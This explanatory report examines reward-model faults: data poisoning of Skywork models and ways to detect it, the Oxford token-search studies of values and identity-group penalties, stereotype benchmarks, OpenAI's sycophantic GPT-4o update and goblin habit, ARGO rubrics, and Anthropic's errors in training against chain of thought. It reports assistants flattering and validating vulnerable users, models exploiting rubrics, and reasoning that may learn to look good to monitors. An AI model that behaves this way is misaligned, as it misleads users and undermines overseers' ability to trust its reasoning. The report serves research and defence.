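Puri and Prakash did not train an assistant with an altered reward model, so the danger to users is an inference. Both models came from Skywork, and other reward models may respond differently. The experiment also does not show that 1,000 bad pairs hidden among 26 million would have the same effect, because the additional training used only harmful pairs.

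A developer can still take some simple precautions. It can download the files from the original publisher and compare their digital fingerprints with the published ones, which would reveal a changed copy. It can also score a fixed set of answers with the original and with any modified version. In the study, further training greatly narrowed the range of scores even when the new data was harmless, so a sudden narrowing is a sign that someone has retrained the model. The developer could then score pairs of sound and harmful advice from several fields to help show whether the model's preferences have changed.

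A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one its publisher released. A developer needs the training data to find out whether the publisher trained the model on harmful pairs or test questions. Anyone can search the 80,000 pairs behind Skywork's first series, but users of the second series have to rely on Skywork's description and their own tests of the finished model.

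## The Oxford studies of values in open reward models

Researchers at the University of Oxford scored every possible one-word answer to a question to find out which subjects and values earn high scores from reward models. They could do this because Skywork and other developers had published their models' weights. Benchmarks such as RewardBench provide little information about this because they use prepared answers.

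### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, which they call exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, emoji and pieces of code. Because the method ranks every token, the researchers did not have to guess in advance what a model might reward.

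The Oxford researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in RewardBench's top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Six started from Llama and four from Gemma.

Even models from the same developer ranked tokens differently. A Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. A Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based model.

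Christian and colleagues suggested that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness had a stronger effect on the Llama-based one. In their 2026 paper, they report that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, which makes this explanation doubtful.

The researchers also compared the ten models with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The data included about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among roughly 7,500 items. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models, which means they put two items in the same order about 78% of the time. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, which means they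 agreed on the order about 65% of the time.

The reward models' low agreement with people is weak evidence that the models are faulty, because the users were volunteers rather than a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not. The disagreement between reward models is harder to dismiss, because all ten scored the same items as answers to the same question. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Developers therefore can't assume that two reward models with similar benchmark scores will reward the same things.

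### Words for identity groups

The most worrying results concern words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 200th among the roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

When the researchers searched for short answers with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" question and a "worst thing" version. A low score therefore does not mean that the model treats the group as bad. Christian and colleagues describe the low scores on both questions as linguistic erasure, because an assistant trained on them might learn to avoid mentioning the group at all.

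They suspect that harmlessness training is responsible. Labellers reject hateful answers, and hateful answers often name a group, so a reward model may learn to penalise the name along with the hatred. Researchers have found a similar fault in software that detects hate speech. Outsiders cannot check this explanation for a reward model whose training data is secret, but the 80,000 pairs used for Skywork's first series are public, so anyone could count how often group names appear in the chosen and rejected answers.

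### Framing, common words and longer answers

The wording of the question affected how finely the models distinguished between answers. The researchers used published ratings of words' emotional tone. In eight of the ten models, scores on the "greatest thing" question changed more with tone among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the "worst thing ever", the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

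People show a similar effect when they choose between options. Labellers are usually asked which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues think this may make reward models less able to separate bad answers from very bad ones. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to discourage harmful answers. Testing the idea would require asking labellers which answer is worse and training a second reward model on their choices.

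Most of the models also gave higher scores to common words. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for emotional tone. The effect then remained statistically significant in eight of ten models for the "worst thing" question, but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best". The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore mixed.

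There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so the researchers used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time, guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how changes in the input would affect the score. They ran it on the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters. An answer consisting of two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4 on the original question, about twice as much as the best single token. A garbled answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" that ended with "This famous response WINS!" scored 7.5.

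### Llama, Gemma and the "Big Two"

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" came from two models and one question. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast held more widely. They used the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into the "Big Two" dimensions of agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "friendship").

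Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions, as expected if the models differ in values and not just in their scores for particular words. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect size. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap by more than 80%.

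Both model families had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. In the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first, "LOVE" scored only 0.11 points lower.

A second dictionary, which covers moral values, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction on both kinds of question, so they may have little to do with values.

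### Tracing the difference to the base models

A reward model starts as a language model, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in Llama and Gemma themselves. They found it in the probabilities that both the pretrained and assistant versions gave to words. The difference therefore existed before anyone trained these models on human preferences.

They also used the mathematics behind DPO, which recovers a score from the probabilities of a trained model and its starting model. The same calculation works for any two language models. The researchers treated Llama as if someone had trained it from Gemma and calculated which words that imaginary training would have rewarded. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, the word's score is

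score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

A word with a probability of 20% in Gemma and 60% in Llama scores 0.4 × ln(3), or about 0.44. The first factor keeps irrelevant tokens from dominating the results. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a large ratio but scores almost zero, because neither model would use it. To validate the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. The measure ranked all ten at the top.

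For small versions of the two assistants, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring word, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". The team also compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma sizes, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The gap generally grew with size.

### How much preference data reduces the difference

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their starting points, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 of Skywork's public comparisons, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another public collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

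With Skywork's data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. It then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. Preference training brought the two models closer by raising scores for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based one.

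In these experiments, the amount of data mattered more than its source. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and Skywork's first dataset are smaller than that, though Meta's dataset for Llama 2 was far larger.

The 100,000 figure is not a general threshold, however. In a further experiment, the team trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 comparisons. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork's data.

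A gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another developer had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, which may also preserve its leanings. The Oxford team's method could have had a milder version of this effect, since it trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might remove the difference with less data.

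### Whether better reward models are less biased

A reward model with a high benchmark score may still have such problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on safety, moral judgement and social bias. The 24 models with RewardBench scores ranged from 47.8 to 95.0. Some of the models were assistants trained with DPO, and the researchers used these assistants' output probabilities to calculate reward scores.

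One test uses 2,123 pairs of sentences from the StereoSet dataset. For example, "My professor is a Hispanic man" is followed either by a sentence saying he entered the country illegally or by one saying he is a legal citizen. A model with no leaning would score the stereotype higher in about half the pairs. The table converts the paper's results for five prominent reward models into percentages.

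| Reward model | RewardBench score | Stereotype scored higher, all pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.0 | 53% | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% |
| Skywork 8B | 92.8 | 51% | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.5 | 54% | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 41% | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% |
| Eurus 7B | 83.2 | 55% | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

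Skywork leans towards stereotypes about gender and profession and against stereotypes about race and religion. These leanings cancel out, so its overall figure of 51% looks neutral. The religion figures are the least certain because they rest on 78 pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 leaned significantly towards gender stereotypes and none leaned significantly the other way.

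Among the 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to stereotype less by race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not by gender (−0.37, not statistically significant). The scores correlated more strongly with accuracy on the safety and moral tests (0.80). But the correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family. They concluded that a model's family predicted stereotyping better than its benchmark rank did, which fits the Oxford findings about inherited values.

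The earlier *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) was more favourable to high-ranking models. It found that eight top reward models all gave significantly different average scores across demographic groups, but that the differences were smaller in the two best-ranked, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and ArmoRM. ArmoRM's apparent gender bias depended on the test. It showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in a second gender test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, but had the strongest leaning towards gender stereotypes of the five models in the table.

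The results also depend on how the researchers set up the test. In the pronoun test, Skywork's model scored the male version higher in 73% of sentences. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence, the figure fell to 61%. On one set of moral questions, a better prompt and properly matched pairs raised INF-ORM's accuracy from 48% to nearly 100%. Outsiders can find such problems in a study because they can rerun the same reward models with different prompts.

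### The access that each finding required

The studies relied on several kinds of access, and not all of them needed the weights.

| Finding | What the researchers needed | What a chat user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Highest- and lowest-scoring words | A score for every token | Only words that the assistant is likely to use |
| Nonsense with high scores | Weights, to calculate gradients | Nothing, unless the assistant had learned to write it |
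| Difference between Llama and Gemma families | Scores, the name of each base model and its word probabilities | Perhaps a habit of answering "love" or "freedom", but not its cause |
| Effect of more preference data | Comparisons, base-model weights and training code | One finished assistant and no versions to compare it with |
| Social stereotypes | Scores for fixed pairs of sentences | Replies shaped by every part of training |

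Exhaustive token search requires only scores, so a company could in principle allow it without releasing anything. Lambert asked for this kind of access in 2023. But running one question through all ten reward models takes about 1.8 million scores, and a company that limited or charged for requests could make the search impractical. Researchers who have the weights can run as many questions as their computers allow. They can also examine the model's internals with tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that its developers tested on reward models from the Skywork and ArmoRM series.

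The Oxford team also checked whether an assistant's word probabilities would have revealed as much as the reward models' scores. For Google's Gemma assistants, words such as "The" and "A" ranked near the top of many lists. When the researchers combined the probabilities for the "best" and "worst" questions, the taboo words that reward models scored low on both did not appear at the bottom. A chat interface provides even less information, because it returns only the words the assistant chooses. Repeated questions might have revealed that one assistant often answers "freedom" and another "love", but not that a reward model penalised a word for gay people.

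In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models from ten language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference comparisons. They found that simple features such as length and toxicity had little effect separately but influenced the learned preferences in combination. This helps explain what reward models learn from this data, but it cannot show what Anthropic's unreleased reward models learned from it.

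### What the findings imply for proprietary systems

There is some reason to expect similar biases at OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers, because a reward model, whoever trains it, can inherit the leanings of the pretrained language model it starts from. The difference between Llama and Gemma also generally grew with model size, so larger models are not obviously safer. The 2025 fairness study found unequal treatment even in NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model.

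But none of these studies tested a reward model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose training may differ in important ways. These companies may use far more than 100,000 comparisons. They can also combine a reward model with rubrics and automatic checks, which would dilute its biases or add others.

One-word answers are also unlike what an assistant normally writes. Reward models learn from full replies, so their scores for a single noun or a fragment of code may be erratic. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers, but they used only one small model to search for those answers and did not formally test whether the main findings carried over.

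The Oxford team also did not train an assistant to see whether the biases reached its users. Differences near the top of the ranking would probably matter most, because an assistant rarely produces the lowest-scoring answers. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 0.41 points above "HOPE". In the earlier example about answer length, a gap of about that size was enough to make one answer appear almost every time. An experiment with an open assistant could settle whether a penalty on a group's name would also change a long answer about that group's history.

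NVIDIA's published reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra would be useful to test next. But scoring a whole vocabulary would be much slower than with the ten models in the Oxford studies, because it writes an assessment before it gives a score.

### Whether developers have changed their models

Scrutiny improves a reward model only if someone acts on it. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its first dataset before the Oxford studies, but it did so to fix a problem with test questions rather than a bias in values. The 2026 Oxford paper mentions no developer that changed a reward model in response to the 2025 findings.

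People also still download the models that the Oxford team criticised. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded 77,305 downloads of Skywork's corrected 8-billion-parameter model in the 30 days to 27 July 2026, and 42,101 of ArmoRM. Both were among the ten models in the 2025 study. These figures suggest that the published findings have not driven people away, although the number of users may be lower because one team can download a model many times.

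Other researchers have developed repairs that anyone who downloads an open reward model can apply without the original developer's help. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models. They reduced the simpler biases by adjusting the finished models with a small amount of labelled data, and report no loss in the quality of the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes earlier methods that train a reward model further on corrective data or edit its final layer.

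Fixing bias in a reward model can introduce new faults, though. The developers of OffsetBias, a reward model in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, trained it on data meant to reduce bias. It had one of the strongest leanings against racial and religious stereotypes, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. A developer that used it to choose between answers could get replies that avoid stereotypes by changing the subject.

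## OpenAI's accounts of its own reward errors

Outsiders cannot run the Oxford tests on the reward models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps those models private. Most of what the public knows about faults in ChatGPT's rewards comes from OpenAI. The company has explained two errors that reached users: an April 2025 update that caused ChatGPT to flatter people, and a habit of mentioning goblins that lasted into 2026. Its researchers have also published ARGO, a method for describing a reward model's preferences in words.

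### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tried a handful of the best on a small share of users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

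OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before users see it, also looked good. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, noticed the problem first. The team tried HH and thought it felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI launched it anyway because test users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

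The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

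### What OpenAI blamed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its early assessment, in a longer account on 2 May, was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly, so the thumbs-up signal had probably amplified the shift.

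A made-up example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the combined reward is 0.1 points higher for a frank reply than for a flattering one, the two replies were equally likely before training, and β is 0.1. After training, the flattering reply appears 27% of the time. A change that narrows the gap by 0.05 points raises this to 38%, which testers might not notice. Three such changes together put the flattering reply 0.05 points ahead, so it appears 62% of the time, a reversal that a developer testing each change separately would miss.

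Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler cause, which is that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's account, but the two accounts differ on what the company knew before the launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

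OpenAI described the version it restored in the rollback as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT annoying in this way. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. It did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

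The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so an explanation of that update doesn't cover most of the spring and summer, when, according to the investigation, ChatGPT kept validating vulnerable users. The reporting does not establish how much any particular reward signal contributed to these cases.

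OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches if a model behaved badly, even if users liked it in trials. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had contained too little information. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for models that are too eager to please.

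Users could see the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI could have traced it to a new reward signal. Researchers still can't confirm that explanation, because OpenAI has kept the data and rewards private and rolled back the ChatGPT update before anyone could study it at length.

### The Model Spec and other statements of aims

OpenAI had already published a rule against this behaviour in its Model Spec, a public document that outlines how the models in its products are intended to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The first version appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision the following February. The Decoder, a news site, quoted the revision's call for a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". Another edition followed on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025).

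OpenAI rewards its models for following the Spec, but in April another signal rewarded flattery, which goes against the Spec. Even someone who had read the whole Spec would have had no reason to expect this.

The Spec also did not reliably show what OpenAI tested. The company had extensive evaluations for some of the Spec's rules, such as those on privacy and on which instructions take priority, but its launch tests did not cover sycophancy. OpenAI conceded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

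A good defence of such documents is that the public rule settled whether ChatGPT's new tone was a fault or a matter of taste. Users could hold OpenAI to its own standard without access to the rewards, and OpenAI judged itself by the same standard in its post-mortem.

That benefit depends on users noticing the fault and on the document covering it. Users can easily recognise praise for a soggy cereal café, but a slight tendency to accept mistaken premises is much harder to spot, because a single conversation would look normal and users can't compare it with the previous version. An unwanted habit that nobody anticipated when writing the document may not break any of its rules.

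Developers can go further and report how well a model follows its document. Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) includes a study of how well the model follows the constitution. Such a study measures behaviour, which is what users care about most. But if a model breaks a rule, readers cannot tell whether the rewards favoured the wrong answer or training failed to teach the right one, and the developer would need to fix each problem differently.

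### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

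After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 the following March, the habit was easy to notice. In a Hacker News post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation and gave examples such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI then looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. Many had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt, which included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", partly explained this. But mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

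To check, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the typical size of the advantage. This percentage could come from 16 datasets out of 21 or from 160 out of 210, which would be much stronger evidence. The size of the advantage also matters, since training can magnify a slight one.

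OpenAI applied the reward for the Nerdy personality only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model learned the habit more generally. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt.

Training on earlier models' outputs probably spread the mentions of goblins further. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. If reinforcement learning has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning teaches the next model to mention them before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were mentioned suspiciously often, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

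OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and similar creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never came with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about such creatures unless clearly relevant.

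### Outsiders' guesses about the cause

Outsiders found that instruction because OpenAI publishes Codex's code. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on 28 April. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on it the same day, after OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. By then the public had been guessing for days, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

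Outsiders could confirm the habit from the Arena website, which plotted how often successive GPT models used words such as "goblin" and "troll" in its traffic. The cause was harder for them to find. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several hypotheses, including that a few human raters had been very fond of goblin imagery.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports the results of questioning five GPT models directly, usually ten times per question. When asked for a creature whose name begins with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked ten times what it would want to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The tests took about an hour, and the post calls them a surface-level study. It tentatively concludes that the results are evidence against an error in RLHF, and that a coding persona might sometimes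 bring out the habit of mentioning goblins.

In its report, OpenAI attributed the habit to a reward after all. The tests probably missed it because they asked for a single word, which left no room for the metaphors in which the goblins mainly appeared. The suggestion about personas was partly right, since the habit had started with a personality.

With access to the Nerdy reward, outsiders could have run a much more direct test by scoring a reply, replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring it again. This would have been a small version of the Oxford team's search, but the outsiders would still have had to suspect the word or search the whole vocabulary.

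OpenAI also did not explain why the reward favored goblins. It does not say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on human ratings or an LLM judge with a rubric, so the raters in the first hypothesis may have played a part. Goodfire's experiment with a planted goblin habit showed that training can teach such a habit, but it does not confirm OpenAI's diagnosis of its own models.

### ARGO's search for a readable rubric

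OpenAI found the goblin problem by comparing outputs that contained words it already suspected. Developers also need a way to find reward model preferences that nobody has thought of. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, proposes a method called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). ARGO searches for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge choose between answers as a given reward model would.

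For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that the first is better. The judge, using a candidate rubric, gives its own probability q. ARGO measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

mismatch = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance and the judge gives it 80%, the mismatch is 0.04. It rises to 0.37 if the judge gives it 50%, and to 1.15 if the judge gives it only 20%. The best rubric has the lowest average mismatch over many pairs. Because the measure uses probabilities, matching the reward model's confident choices lowers the average more than matching its near-ties.

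The search uses reinforcement learning and repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and usually a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs, and ARGO scores the rubric by how closely the verdicts match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writing model so that it produces high-scoring rubrics more often.
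4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writing model's prompt to reflect what worked and what failed.

The reward model and the judge stay the same throughout. ARGO needs only the reward model's preferences between answers, so it works without access to the model's internals.

### What two groups of raters had taught the reward models

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on different people's choices. Population A was a general group similar to ChatGPT's users. Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The table summarises the preferences in the published excerpts.

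| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main priorities | Relevance and usable content such as code, lists and names | The exact answer requested, at a suitable length |
| Accuracy | Fourth in the list of criteria | Second, with penalties for invented details |
| User's opinions | Accepts the premise and affirms the user's view | Avoids excessive validation |
| Uncertainty | May penalise caution or refusal to guess | Prefers one targeted question to a guess |
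| Unrequested extras | Rewards relevant suggestions | Penalises extra options and tips |

Under Population A's rubric, concrete content is "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" are present. Training on such a reward could teach an assistant to give confident, specific answers that are wrong. The researchers also describe the reward model as mildly sycophantic and connect it with the failure of GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's 2025 explanation, since Population A resembles the people who click the thumbs-up button. The support is indirect because these raters compared pairs of answers, whereas ChatGPT users rate individual replies.

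The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the researchers cannot attribute every difference to the people. A fair comparison would give both groups the same pairs. Population B's preferences are also not independent evidence for OpenAI's policies, because the experts knew those policies and their choices presumably trained the reward model to reflect some of them. Similarly, Meta's tests for annotators favoured people who already agreed with its staff.

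In a separate experiment, the researchers examined a reward model trained on people's judgements of web page designs. ARGO's rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. The researchers suggest adding another signal for functionality. They could identify this fix because the rubric was readable.

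### How far to trust an ARGO rubric

On Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate on pairs that ARGO had not seen in training, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the raters' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model gives ARGO a clearer target because it smooths out noise in individual choices.

There may also be a simpler reason, which is how the researchers measured accuracy. Elsewhere in the post, they define it as agreement with the reward model. If they used that definition for both groups of rubrics, only the first group had already been tuned to that measure. If they instead tested the second group against the raters' choices, disagreement among raters would have limited its score. The post does not make clear which comparison they made.

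An accuracy of 76% also means that the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. The rubric therefore has substantial gaps, and could leave out some of the reward model's worst faults. If answers mention goblins in only 1% of the pairs, a rule about goblins could change the verdict on at most 1% of pairs, so a search for the best average match could easily miss it. The search might miss the Oxford team's finding about names for groups of people for the same reason.

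Midway through Population B's training, one rubric gave 30% of the score to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy and 5% to safety. This rubric was only one attempt to imitate the reward model, so these figures are not necessarily OpenAI's weights. Later, more accurate rubrics mostly dropped explicit weights and let the judge combine the criteria.

Sodhi and colleagues also acknowledge that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse if people want different things from, say, a sales report and a legal document. They had not tested whether deleting an unwanted criterion from the rubric and training an assistant on the result would improve its behaviour, though they propose to do so. Models can also learn to exploit rubrics, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses.

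Outsiders could test ARGO on open reward models, whose faults are partly known. For example, they could run it on Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and check whether the rubric includes the bias towards gender stereotypes that researchers found by other means. This would show how much an ARGO rubric tends to miss, but it could not confirm the two rubrics OpenAI published.

### What OpenAI published and withheld

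OpenAI disclosed different things in each case, but never enough for someone else to repeat the analysis.

| Case | Published | Withheld | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Dates, kinds of signal, account of the testing | User ratings, reward models, weights between signals | The ratings, the weights before and after, and the withdrawn model |
| Goblins | Rates of use, most of the cause, part of the Nerdy prompt | Nerdy reward, training outputs, fine-tuning data | Pairs of outputs with the scores they received |
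| ARGO | Method, excerpts from rubrics, some accuracy figures | Both preference datasets, both reward models, code | The reward models' preferences on a fixed set of pairs |

OpenAI could easily publish invented replies with and without the word "goblin", along with the Nerdy reward's score for each. This would not expose any user's conversations. For a reward model in current use, it could also publish an ARGO rubric and the rubric's accuracy. Competitors would learn something about OpenAI's priorities from either, but much less than from the reward model itself.

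### The limits of voluntary post-mortems

OpenAI also chose when to publish. Its accounts of the GPT-4o update followed days of complaints. In the second, it promised to communicate even subtle changes to ChatGPT and to explain known limitations. Yet it measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 and did not explain it until April 2026, a day after Gizmodo's report. OpenAI may have considered the habit too trivial to announce.

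The goblin fault was also easy to admit because it was funny and mostly harmless. Admitting a serious error carries more legal risk. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave it reason to be careful about what it conceded. The public can't tell how many reward errors OpenAI has found but not disclosed.

Other developers can still use these accounts without verifying them. A company that trains on user ratings now has a reason to test for flattery before launch. A company that offers several personalities can check whether a habit rewarded in one has appeared in the others, and search its fine-tuning data for that habit before training the next model on the data.

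Anthropic has disclosed a different kind of training error, in which the reward function had access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses these cases. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it had already disclosed a smaller, separate error. It is less clear whether Google has described a reward error in its Gemini models in comparable detail.

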